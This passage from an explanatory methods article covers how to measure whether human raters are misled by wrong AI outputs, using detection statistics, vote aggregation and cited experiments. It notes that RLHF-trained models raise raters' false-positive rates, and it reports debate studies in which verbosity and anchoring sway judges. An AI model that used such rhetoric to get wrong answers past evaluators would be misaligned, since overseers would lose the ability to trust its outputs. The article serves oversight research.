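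Misleading outputs can also break the assumption that the two bell curves are equally wide. Suppose 30 of 100 wrong outputs look exactly like correct ones and the other 70 are plainly wrong. A lenient rater who accepts 90% of the correct outputs will accept 27 of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.89. A strict rater who accepts 50% of the correct outputs will accept 15 of the wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.04. The strict rater seems much less able, even though both raters see the same differences between outputs. Asking for ratings on a scale helps, because the experimenter can calculate both acceptance rates at several cut-offs and check whether d′ stays the same.

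Averaging acceptance rates across raters also distorts d′. *Plausibility as Failure* found that evaluators had personal thresholds for what counts as good enough, even after the researchers had simplified the task. Suppose one rater accepts 98% of correct outputs and 50% of wrong ones, while a stricter rater accepts 50% and 2%. Each has a d′ of about 2, but their average acceptance rates of 74% and 26% give a d′ of only 1.29. Calculating d′ for each rater and then averaging the results is therefore better.

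This requires a reasonable number of judgments from each person. If a rater accepts all 25 correct outputs, the acceptance rate is 100% and its z value is infinite. The usual fix is to count 24.5 acceptances out of 25. This works for an occasional perfect score, but not when everyone judges only three or four items.

### Why a study needs correct outputs as well

A study that contains only wrong outputs yields one acceptance rate, which is not enough to calculate two measures. A rater who rejects everything will get a perfect score on such a study. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) raises this problem for AI models that look for errors in medical text, noting that a bias toward one response can produce high accuracy when the test covers only one kind of item.

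The same gap makes a rise in false positives hard to interpret. Suppose raters accept 30% of one model's wrong outputs and 50% of another's. If their acceptance of correct outputs also rises, from 70% to 90%, the figures match those of Groups A and B, and sensitivity has not fallen. If acceptance of correct outputs stays at 70%, d′ falls by half, from 1.05 to 0.52. The second result is much stronger evidence that the wrong outputs have become harder to recognize. The same check applies to the higher false-positive rates that Wen and colleagues found after RLHF.

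Correct outputs are most useful when they resemble the wrong ones. The work on clinical errors recommends scoring models on pairs of texts that are as similar as possible apart from the error. A model can then succeed only by detecting the error, since cues such as length or topic won't help. Some clinical datasets already contain suitable pairs, but the tests built on them score each text separately. With human raters, the experimenter would normally show each person only one text from each pair, since seeing both would reveal where to look.

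### What guessing can explain

Some raters don't read what they judge. If they make up a known share of the judgments, a simple model can remove their effect:

observed acceptance = λg + (1 − λ)f.

Here λ is the share of judgments made without attention, g is the rate at which inattentive raters accept, and f is the rate at which attentive raters accept. Suppose that raters accept 46% of wrong outputs, that a fifth of the judgments are inattentive (λ = 0.2) and that inattentive raters accept half the time (g = 0.5). Then

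0.46 = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × f, so f = 0.36 / 0.8 = 0.45.

Removing the guesses changes the rate by one percentage point. Coin flips could account for all of the false positives only if 92% of the judgments were coin flips.

The rate at which raters accept correct outputs usually rules out such a high share of coin flips. If 92% of judgments were coin flips, raters could accept at most 54% of the correct outputs. If they accept 80%, coin flips can make up no more than 40% of the judgments, because a coin flip rejects a correct output half the time. Even at this limit, attentive raters would accept 43% of the wrong outputs.

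The same formula covers accidental button presses. Pressing the wrong button in one judgment out of ten produces the same results, on average, as flipping a coin in one judgment out of five, because half of the coin flips are right.

The result is much more sensitive to how inattentive raters respond. The table gives the attentive rate f for the same observed rate of 46%:

| Share of inattentive judgments (λ) | Inattentive raters accept 10% | They accept 50% | They accept 90% |
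|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 46% | 41% |
| 20% | 55% | 45% | 35% |
| 40% | 70% | 43% | 17% |

If inattentive raters usually click "correct", much of the observed rate may come from them. If their share (λ) is about 51% and they accept 90% of outputs (g), they could account for every false positive. Correct outputs could still have an 80% acceptance rate if attentive raters accept about 70% of them. If inattentive raters usually click "incorrect", they hide some of the false positives that attentive raters make. An experimenter who assumes that inattentive raters answer by coin flip should therefore have a reason. Effort checks can help estimate λ, and raters' answers on items they demonstrably did not read can help estimate g.

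Both quantities may change during a session. Gyles, McCarley and Yamani (2023), in *Psychometric curves reveal changes in bias, lapse rate, and guess rate*, studied an online vigilance task, in which people monitor a monotonous display. They varied the stimuli from trial to trial and fitted a curve that separates sensitivity, bias, lapses of attention and guesses. The curve can isolate lapses because attentive people make almost no errors on the easiest trials. Between the first and last four minutes, participants became stricter, lapsed more often and guessed "yes" less often. It was unclear whether their sensitivity changed. People who judge written arguments may tire differently, but the result is a good reason to randomize the order of correct and wrong outputs. If most wrong outputs came last, fatigue would affect them more.

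Inattention also lowers d′. Suppose attentive raters accept 90% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 1.81. If a fifth of the judgments become coin flips, the observed rates move to 82% and 34%, and d′ falls to 1.33. A fall in d′ alone therefore does not show that the outputs have become more misleading.

### When raters accept wrong outputs more often than correct ones

There is one pattern that random guessing cannot produce. Suppose that inattention is blind to content, so that λ and g are the same for correct and wrong outputs. Applying the guessing formula to each kind and subtracting gives

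observed gap = (1 − λ) × attentive gap,

where each gap is the acceptance rate for correct outputs minus the rate for wrong ones. More guessing brings the two rates closer together until, when every judgment is a guess, they meet. It never makes them cross. If raters accept wrong outputs more often than correct ones, and the difference is too large for chance, something other than content-blind noise must be at work.

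Suppose raters accept 40 of 100 correct outputs and 60 of 100 wrong ones. Their d′ is −0.51, and the gap of 20 percentage points is almost three times its standard error. If a fifth of these judgments are coin flips, the attentive raters accept 37.5% of the correct outputs and 62.5% of the wrong ones, so noise has reduced the gap from 25 points to 20.

This reversal is the strongest pattern that acceptance rates alone can provide, but mislabeled outputs can cause it as well as misleading ones. Across a whole collection, that would require labels less accurate than coin flips, which is unlikely. It is more plausible in a small set that someone selected because the raters disagreed with the labels.

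Raters may also have believed the wrong answer before they saw the output. In the best-known question from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Shown both answers without any explanation, they may well accept "10 cents" more often. Such errors are systematic rather than random, even though no argument has misled the raters. The experimenter can measure this effect by giving a separate group the question without any output, or with only the answers.

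Finally, the correct and wrong outputs may come from different kinds of questions. In the following example, raters prefer correct outputs on both a familiar topic and an obscure one, but most of the wrong outputs concern the familiar topic:

| | Familiar topic | Obscure topic | All outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | accept 18 of 20 (90%) | accept 32 of 80 (40%) | accept 50 of 100 |
| Wrong outputs | accept 56 of 80 (70%) | accept 4 of 20 (20%) | accept 60 of 100 |

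Within each topic, the raters accept correct outputs 20 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but when the topics are pooled, they seem to prefer the wrong ones by 10 points. This happens because raters more readily accept statements about topics they know, and more of the wrong outputs are on those topics. Matching the outputs removes the problem, and the cleanest match is a correct and a wrong answer to the same question.

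Some raters may have been misled even if raters overall accept correct outputs more often than wrong ones. Suppose that ten of 100 wrong outputs contain invented quotations and fool 90% of raters, while the other 90 fool only 10%. Overall, raters accept 18% of the wrong outputs. If they accept 80% of the correct ones, d′ is 1.76, which indicates good discrimination, even though half of all the false positives come from those ten outputs. Raters accept these ten more often than correct outputs, but the experimenter can see this only by examining them separately, and the result is convincing only if the experimenter chose that group before seeing the ratings.

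### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Experiments on AI advice provide the two rates that this method needs. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the first of three studies, 121 of the 359 participants worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, next to each question. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the usual tempting error, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. Participants typed their own answers and were free to ignore the chatbot.

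When participants opened the chat, they followed correct advice on 92.7% of trials and faulty advice on 79.8%. They opened it on 54.4% of the trials with correct advice available and 52.8% of those with faulty advice, or roughly 450 and 440 trials respectively. Across all trials with faulty advice available, participants opened the chat and followed the advice about 42% of the time.

The formulas give

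d′ = 1.45 − 0.83 = 0.62 and c = −½ × (1.45 + 0.83) = −1.14.

Participants could somewhat distinguish correct advice from faulty advice, but they were strongly inclined to follow both. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, they would have followed about 62% of the correct advice and 38% of the faulty advice.

The choice of trials strongly affects the value of c. Berger and colleagues analyzed ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions and spotting false headlines, counting only cases where the person's own judgment differed from the AI's. People adopted about 34% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice. These averages give a d′ of 0.43, not far below the value for Shaw and Nave's participants, but a strict c of +0.63.

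The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Suppose 60 of 100 people already believe the wrong answer an AI gives them, and eight of the other 40 switch to it. Then 68% end up with the AI's answer, but only 20% of those who disagreed with it changed their minds. Shaw and Nave did not ask for an answer before the chat, so their figure includes people who already had the tempting error in mind. It also covers only people who chose to ask the AI, and participants who trusted AI more opened the chat more often. Berger and colleagues' figure leaves out everyone who agreed with the AI from the start.

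Shaw and Nave call their main finding "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They counted it as surrender whenever a participant followed faulty advice, whether the participant copied the answer without reading the explanation or read it carefully and found it convincing. The guessing model can't separate these two cases. If an inattentive participant copies whatever the chatbot gives, g is 1, and copying could account for all of the faulty answers that participants followed. Attentive participants would then have followed no faulty advice and about 64% of the correct advice. To find out what the explanations contributed, an experimenter would have to compare them with bare answers from the same chatbot.

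Comparison with the group that had no chatbot shows that faulty advice caused some errors. Participants working alone answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. With the chatbot available, accuracy rose to 71.0% when its advice was correct and fell to 31.5% when its advice was faulty. If the chatbot affected only participants who opened it, the whole drop of about 14 percentage points came from the roughly 53% of trials on which they opened it, and accuracy on those trials would have fallen by about 27 points. Participants followed the faulty advice on about 80% of those trials, so in roughly a third of the cases where they followed it, the advice turned a correct answer into a wrong one. In most of the other cases, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

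The later studies changed the conditions under which people worked. The percentages below again cover only trials on which participants opened the chat:

| Study and condition | Followed correct advice | Followed faulty advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 0.62 | −1.14 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 0.19 | −0.76 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per question | 67.4% | 72.3% | −0.14 | −0.52 |
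| Study 3, no bonus or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 0.31 | −1.00 |
| Study 3, bonus and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.22 | −0.81 |

These d′ values all come from combined totals, so they may understate individual participants' sensitivity. Each person answered only seven questions, with the chat open about half the time, which is too little data to calculate d′ for each participant.

Under time pressure, participants followed faulty advice 4.9 percentage points more often than correct advice, on roughly 340 trials of each kind. Content-blind noise cannot produce a real reversal like this, but the gap is only about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be chance. Shaw and Nave tested whether the time limit changed how selectively people followed advice and found no reliable effect. Even a real reversal could have arisen without reliance on the advice, because the faulty answers were the ones that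 come to mind first, and a hurried participant might have typed one anyway.

Some participants in Study 3 were offered 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they had been right. Their d′ was 1.22, compared with 0.31 for the others, while c differed much less. They followed correct advice slightly more often and faulty advice much less often, so they had not simply become suspicious of the chatbot. People could evidently detect many of the faulty answers once they had a reason to check. The bonus and the feedback came together, so the study can't show which mattered.

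Even these participants followed faulty advice on 57.7% of the trials where they opened the chat. Each participant also answered one randomly placed question without the chatbot. Those with the bonus and feedback got that question right 64.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% when the chatbot was available but faulty. Their prior misconceptions can't explain the drop, because they had the same ones when they worked alone.

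## What does agreement among raters show?

Group A's 30% error rate in the 200-output example could reflect guessing or shared mistakes. An experimenter can find out which by asking several people to judge each output. Raters tend to guess wrong or slip on different outputs, so these errors produce disagreement. If most raters accept the same wrong output, chance is a poor explanation. Agreement is harder to interpret than disagreement, though, because raters can agree just as strongly when they are all wrong.

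### Bias and noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide error into bias, the average error of a set of judgments, and noise, the scatter around that average. They compare judgments to shots at a target. Someone who sees only the back of the target can measure how widely the holes scatter but not how far they are from the bullseye. Similarly, an experimenter can measure disagreement among raters without a gold label, but needs one to measure bias.

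Suppose that n raters each state a probability that an output is correct, and the experimenter averages their answers. Each rater's error has a part that all the raters share and a part that is individual. Averaging leaves the shared part as it is, while the individual parts tend to cancel. If the raters judge independently, the average has

mean squared error = bias² + noise²/n,

where noise is the standard deviation of the individual ratings.

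Take two wrong outputs, for which the ideal rating is 0. Raters give the clumsy one an average probability of 0.2 and the convincing one an average of 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both cases:

| | Bias | Noise | Squared error, one rater | Squared error, average of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy output | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Convincing output | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Raters disagree as much about the clumsy output as about the convincing one, so their disagreement does not show that the convincing one is far more misleading. Using nine raters instead of one removes 62% of the squared error for the clumsy output but only 14% for the convincing one.

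Bias in this sense means anything that pushes raters in the same direction. A common misconception or a lenient threshold would affect the table in the same way as an invented quotation.

### Majority votes

A majority vote also removes noise and leaves shared errors. If nine independent raters are each right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(9, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁹⁻ᵏ, for k from 5 to 9,

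where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. When p is 65%, the majority is right 83% of the time. On an item that misleads people, so that each rater is right only 35% of the time, the majority is right just 17% of the time.

The next table shows the same calculation for panels of different sizes. The last two columns are for a hypothetical collection in which 80% of items are ordinary (p = 65%) and 20% are misleading (p = 35%).

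| Raters per item | Majority right, ordinary item | Majority right, misleading item | Majority right, whole collection | Share of errors on misleading items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 59% | 32% |
| 3 | 72% | 28% | 63% | 39% |
| 9 | 83% | 17% | 70% | 55% |
| 25 | 94% | 6% | 76% | 80% |

Larger panels improve overall accuracy, which may reassure the experimenter, but they can never raise it above 80%. As the panel grows, misleading items make up more of the remaining errors, and the panel's verdicts on them become more one-sided.

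Raters can agree on a wrong answer even when nobody has misled them. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked art professionals to sort 90 twentieth-century artworks by market price. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, but the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals all knew that expensive works are rare and leaned toward a low price when unsure, so the majority vote counted the same knowledge once for each voter.

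### Agreement coefficients

Researchers usually report agreement as a coefficient that allows for chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a common choice, is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

For accept-or-reject verdicts, observed disagreement is how often two verdicts on the same output differ. Expected disagreement is how often two verdicts would differ if all the verdicts were shuffled across outputs. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

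Group A accepts half of all outputs, so its expected disagreement is 50%. If its raters all know the same 40% of the answers and guess the rest, two raters disagree on 30% of items, and alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40. If they all make the same errors, they never disagree and alpha is 1, even though a larger panel could not correct those errors.

Experimenters use high agreement to support a gold label. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about policies. Three raters scored its answers from 0 to 2, with an alpha of 0.894 for whether an answer was grounded in its sources and 0.687 for whether it was correct. The paper concludes that this strong agreement makes the human consensus a stable reference for testing an AI rater. Similar raters would probably give similar scores, but alpha would have been just as high if all three had misread the same policy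 in the same way.

A low alpha can mislead as well. In *TS-Skill* (2026), six to ten experts reviewed each AI-written question about data recorded over time. The share of questions that at least 80% of the reviewers accepted rose from 87.9% for the weakest question-writing model to 97.1% for the strongest, while alpha fell.

Suppose two raters disagree on 10 of 100 outputs. If they both accept 45 of the others and reject 45, alpha is 0.80. If they both accept all 90, alpha is about −0.05, because two people who each accept 95% of outputs would disagree on only about 10% by chance. An experimenter who studies only wrong outputs that nearly everyone accepts will therefore find a low alpha, even though the raters share almost all their errors.

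Disagreement can also come from steady differences in leniency. If one rater accepts 22 outputs that another rejects, and the other accepts two that the first rejects, then

total disagreement = difference in acceptances + 2 × smaller one-sided disagreement
24 = 20 + 2 × 2.

Only four of the 24 disagreements concern which outputs to accept. The other 20 follow from the difference in how many outputs each rater accepts. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applied this identity to AI raters that flagged people as depressed. The more accurate raters disagreed 40% of the time, and unequal flagging rates accounted for 38 of those 40 percentage points. The lenient raters flagged almost everyone the strict ones did, plus others, so an experimenter would be badly wrong to attribute such disagreement to guessing.

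### Inferring the truth from votes

A majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. The Dawid–Skene method instead estimates the right answers and each rater's accuracy together, without gold labels. According to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019), Dawid and Skene proposed it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, and it has been widely used in crowdsourcing ever since.

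*Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes the two steps that the method alternates between. One step chooses the most probable label for each item, using the current estimates of the raters' reliability. The other uses those labels to update the estimates. The full method gives each rater separate error rates for correct and wrong outputs, but a single accuracy per rater is enough to show where the method fails.

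Suppose that five raters judge 100 outputs. Seventy are ordinary, and each rater misjudges seven of these, with no two raters misjudging the same one. The other 30 are wrong and contain invented quotations. Raters 1, 2 and 3 believe the quotations and accept all 30 outputs, while raters 4 and 5 look the quotations up and reject all 30. The true accuracy is therefore 63% for raters 1 to 3 and 93% for raters 4 and 5.

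1. The method starts from the majority vote. This gives the right label to all 70 ordinary outputs, but it labels the other 30 "correct" by three votes to two.
2. It compares each rater with these labels. Raters 1 to 3 match on 63 + 30 = 93 outputs, so their estimated accuracy is 93%. Raters 4 and 5 match on only 63, so theirs is 63%.
3. It weights the votes. A rater with accuracy a multiplies the odds in favor of their verdict by a/(1 − a), which is 13.3 for an accuracy of 93% and 1.7 for 63%. If correct and wrong were equally likely beforehand, the odds that a misleading output is correct become 13.3³/1.7², or about 800 to 1.
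4. No label has changed, so another round gives the same accuracies, and the procedure stops.

The method has swapped the two groups' accuracies and turned a narrow majority into near certainty. With the true accuracies, the odds would have been about 36 to 1 that each of these outputs was wrong. The method would also have stopped at the true labels if it had started there, but the false solution fits the votes better because three raters share the mistake and only two avoid it.

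The cause is the assumption, stated in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021), that once an item's true label is known, raters' errors are independent of one another and each rater's response depends on the item only through that label. Under this assumption, all wrong outputs are interchangeable, which is not true of the 30 with invented quotations.

If raters 4 and 5 were each right 63% of the time and erred independently, both would be wrong on about 14 of the 100 outputs. According to the estimated labels, both are wrong on 30. An experimenter who checks for this excess can tell that the raters are not independent, but not which side shares the mistake. Reliable gold labels for a few of the disputed outputs would show which side it is.

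### When the minority is right

Prelec and colleagues propose a way to recover the right answer when most people are wrong. Raters answer the question and predict how others will answer. The method then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, meaning the one that is more popular than the raters predicted.

Their main example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and historic city in that state. A minority knows that the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 60% would say yes if the true answer is no, and 90% would say yes if the true answer is yes. If people know these two percentages but not which case is real, their predictions of the yes vote will fall between 60% and 90%. The actual yes vote is 60%, below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular and wins.

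The predictions help because people who think Philadelphia is the capital expect nearly everyone to agree, while those who know it is Harrisburg also know why others will get it wrong and expect to be outnumbered. Weighting the votes by confidence would not have reversed this result, because both groups were about equally sure.

Across 490 items, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals but by only 14% on general-knowledge questions answered by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks. For most of those general-knowledge questions, the average prediction was close to an even split, which left the method little chance to overturn the majority. Rating studies that recruit from similar platforms may have the same problem.

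The method could correct a panel's verdict on a misleading output if some raters see through it. Suppose that 60% of raters accept an answer with an invented quotation and predict that 95% will accept it. The other 40% have checked the quotation, but predict that 70% will be fooled. The average prediction is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 70% = 85%, well above the actual 60%, so the method rejects the answer. If nobody checks the quotation, no rater has the knowledge the method relies on. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that when the available evidence is misleading, the answer that best fits it may be wrong.

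### Do the raters vary, or the items?

With enough ratings, an experimenter can measure how much of the variation comes from the people and how much from the items. The usual tool is a mixed-effects model, which requires each rater to judge several items and each item to have several raters. In simplified form,

log-odds of the right answer = overall level + rater effect + item effect + remainder.

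A rater who does worse than others on the same items gets a negative rater effect, and an item on which most raters do worse than usual gets a negative item effect. The remainder contains slips and a rater's particular reactions to an item. Adding the effects as log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, keeps the probability between 0 and 1.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of this kind to an experiment in which people checked GPT-4's answers to 48 specialist questions. Their model predicted the probability that a participant assigned to the right answer. The standard deviation was 0.29 for participants and 0.85 for items.

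If an average participant gives the right answer a 70% probability on an average item, the same participant would give it 50% on an item one standard deviation harder. A participant one standard deviation less accurate would give it 64% on the average item. The variance across items is about 8.6 times the variance across participants (0.85²/0.29²). The model also included an effect for each of the four topics, but the fit was singular for this part, which usually means that the estimated variation has shrunk to zero.

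Pure guessing would not make some items consistently harder than others, so variation of this size suggests that the items themselves differ. Some may be more difficult, as most people may get a question about surgery wrong whatever GPT-4 answers. Misleading content could also explain the variation, because GPT-4 was wrong on 12 of the 48 questions and some of its arguments may have been more convincing than others. The model can't separate these explanations because it gives each item a single effect, which applies to ratings made both before and after participants saw GPT-4's answer.

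One more term would help:

log-odds = overall level + rater effect + item effect + (output effect × shown) + remainder,

where "shown" is 0 before the rater sees the output and 1 afterwards, and each output has its own effect. A hard question lowers ratings of the right answer at both points, while a misleading output lowers them only once people have read it. Recchia and colleagues collected ratings just before and just after participants read the answer, so their data could support this comparison.

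### How many raters does each output need?

In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) studied how to divide a fixed number of ratings between more items and more raters per item. They simulated ratings that resembled five real datasets, most of them on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. They then looked for combinations of items and raters per item that reliably distinguished a simulated model that answered just as the human raters did from one whose answers contained added noise. For every dataset, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one performance measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

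Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, conclude that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, but that adding items helps more than adding raters when the aim is only to compare a model with the majority vote. All of these simulations use the human votes as the gold standard, so they show how many ratings it takes to reproduce human opinion but can't show how many it takes to reach the correct answer.

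The same choice applies to experiments on misleading outputs. More outputs give a better estimate of the overall false-positive rate, but identifying which outputs fool people takes more raters per output. Suppose raters judge 100 wrong outputs by flipping coins. With five raters per output, about 19 of the outputs will get at least four acceptances and look convincing. With 20 raters per output, on average fewer than one will get at least 16.

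Each rating adds less information when the same people judge many outputs. A lenient rater who judges 20 outputs makes all 20 more likely to be accepted, so those ratings are not independent. When Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this in a dataset where the same people had rated comments in batches of 20, the number of ratings needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. Experimenters need to record who gave each rating so that they can fit a mixed-effects model or correct for the overlap.

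### Votes and discussions after a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether panels of raters can overcome mistaken beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. One pair was about whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or researched them and concluded that they were not viable. No outside experts checked the statements, so some may be mislabeled.

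Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair of statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The experiments included 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the basic debate condition, participants chose a statement, read the debate and chose again. The share who were right rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

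After the experiments, Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three, which never met, and counted their answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting votes in proportion to confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The weighted vote after the debate was the most accurate panel method, but it was right in only two more groups than the simple majority.

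Most of the improvement of almost 20 percentage points came from the debate rather than the voting. In the three experiments that supplied the panel members, about 59% of individuals were right after the debate. Three independent raters with that accuracy would reach a correct majority 63% of the time, which is almost exactly what the simple vote achieved.

Weighted voting also left many shared errors in place. After the debate, groups using it were right 86.1% of the time when most members had started with the true general belief, but only 44.4% of the time (up from 19.4%) when most had started with the false one. Discussion did not improve accuracy either, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% when small groups talked for three to ten minutes after reading a debate.

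Discussion had clearer effects on panels of AI raters. In one set of panels, experimenters used copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and instructed each copy to hold either the true or the false general belief. In panels of three, minority members changed their answer in 25.1% of cases, compared with 8.2% for majority members. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%, and accuracy fell. Unanimity after a discussion may show only which side had more members at the start, so experimenters should collect each rater's verdict before anyone talks.

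Correct minorities in these panels gave way more often than incorrect ones:

| Panel | Correct minority members who switched | Incorrect minority members who switched |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three members, mixed models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven members, mixed models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may have been more persuasive, or that the models held more firmly to the false belief they had been given. The gap for three copies of one model could also be due to chance. Mixed panels showed the opposite pattern, but the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only when panels had seven members. The mixed panels varied both the models and their demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity protected the correct minority.

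## Was the rater misled, careless or unqualified?

Agreement among raters doesn't show why they accepted a wrong output. Suppose ten raters all approve a proof in which line six divides by a quantity that may be zero. Some were misled by the word "clearly" at the start of line six and would have checked the line if that word weren't there. Some were careless and never read line six. The rest were unqualified and read every line without knowing that this one needed checking.

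The difference matters because a developer can pay careless raters to take more care and replace unqualified ones with specialists, but a misleading output may fool even careful specialists.

### What each explanation predicts

An experimenter can change one feature of the experiment and see whether raters still accept the wrong answer:

| Change | Misled raters | Careless raters | Unqualified raters |
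|---|---|---|---|
| More time or higher pay | Accept it less often only if they check what convinced them | Accept it less often | Accept it about as often |
| The same answer without its argument | Accept it less often | Accept it about as often | Accept it about as often |
| A judgment before they see the output | Doubt the wrong answer at first, then accept it | Show no steady movement toward the wrong answer | Are wrong or guessing at first, and remain so |
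| A plainer version of the same wrong answer | Accept it less often if the style convinced them | Accept it about as often | Accept it about as often |

Giving raters more time and pay is the least useful way to test whether an output misled them. Careless raters should improve, but misled raters may also improve if they use the time to look up a suspicious quotation, or become more convinced if they spend it studying the argument. In Shaw and Nave's third study, a bonus and feedback made people less likely to follow faulty advice, but this doesn't prove that the people who got neither were merely careless.

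Removing the AI's explanation is a more direct test. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, studied 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions with AI advice. Adding an explanation lowered the students' accuracy by 4.6 percentage points when the advice was wrong and raised it by 4.3 points when the advice was right. Students who ignored the explanations can't have contributed to either change, and gaps in medical knowledge affected decisions both with and without explanations. The similar size of the gain and the loss suggests that explanations made students more willing to follow any advice, without making them better at recognizing bad advice.

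The three explanations can also combine, because hurried raters may be easier to mislead. To measure this, an experimenter has to vary the time and the argument together. Here is an invented example, showing how many raters accept a wrong answer:

| | With the argument | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes | 60% | 45% |
| Thirty minutes | 35% | 33% |

Even with plenty of time and no argument, 33% of raters accept the answer, because they lack the knowledge to reject it or already believed it. Hurry alone adds 12 percentage points and the argument alone adds 2. Another 13 points, which bring the total to 60%, appear only when raters are hurried and also see the argument. If an experimenter kept the argument and gave raters more time, acceptance would fall from 60% to 35%. About half of that drop depends on the argument, so an experimenter who varied only the time might wrongly attribute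 all of it to carelessness.

A rater's lack of knowledge can also make an argument more persuasive. Raters who can't check a proof may go by how confident it sounds. If they would have doubted the same proof worded less confidently, they were misled as well as unqualified. The experimenter can test for this by giving both versions to specialists and non-specialists.

Asking raters for a judgment before they see the output, as Recchia and colleagues did, shows what the raters already believed. But people who have committed to an answer may defend it, so the output may seem less persuasive than it would have without the earlier judgment. The experimenter can avoid this by taking the first judgment from a separate group, but then can't see which raters changed their minds.

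### Moving the rhetoric from one side to the other

Comparing an argument with a plainer version of it keeps the answer the same and changes only how the answer is defended. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used this comparison in debates about four detective stories. In each debate, one AI model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both described the scene, made their case and replied to each other. The raters had not read the story and had to name the culprit from the debate alone.

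The experimenters first produced a plain debate for each story. They then rewrote one side's argument and reply using one of four rhetorical techniques, leaving the other side's words and both opening descriptions unchanged. They kept only rewritten debates that had moved at least one of six AI raters toward the rewritten side.

Each technique appeared equally often on the true side and the false side. If the experimenters had applied the techniques only to the false side, a fall in accuracy would have had two possible explanations. The technique might have drawn raters toward the side that used it, or it might have confused them and made their verdicts more random. Suppose that 70% of raters identify the culprit in a plain debate. The two explanations then predict different results when the technique moves to the true side:

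| Effect of the technique | Share who are right when the false side uses it | Share who are right when the true side uses it |
|---|---|---|
| It confuses raters | 60% | 60% |
| It draws raters to the side using it | 60% | 80% |

The crossed design therefore separates a technique's influence on raters from the correctness of their answers. A technique that works for whichever side uses it has influence, even if half the raters it sways choose the right answer.

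Liu and colleagues analyzed verdicts from 369 raters, each of whom judged one debate. Raters chose side A, which always spoke first, 66.9% of the time when it used a technique and 49.7% of the time when side B did, a difference of 17.2 percentage points. The reported effect is half of this, an average shift of 8.6 points toward the side using the technique (95% interval: 2.9 to 14.2). In the debates where one side used a technique, 58.6% of raters chose that side, compared with about 50% expected if the technique had no effect.

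However, accuracy did not change. Raters named the culprit in about 51% of plain debates and 52% of manipulated ones, because the techniques helped the true side as often as the false one. An experimenter who looked only at overall accuracy would have concluded that the techniques had no effect.

Carelessness and lack of skill can't easily explain the shift. A rater who ignored the text could not have responded to the rhetoric, and the experimenters assigned people to debates on a fixed rotation, which should have spread ability evenly. The result is good evidence that presentation influenced verdicts. It is weaker evidence about any particular technique:

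| Technique | What the manipulated side did | Shift toward that side (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Gave a longer argument with an additional reason | 11.1 points (−0.8 to 22.3) |
| Anchoring | Kept returning to one fact from the opening and weighed everything else against it | 9.2 points (−2.4 to 20.4) |
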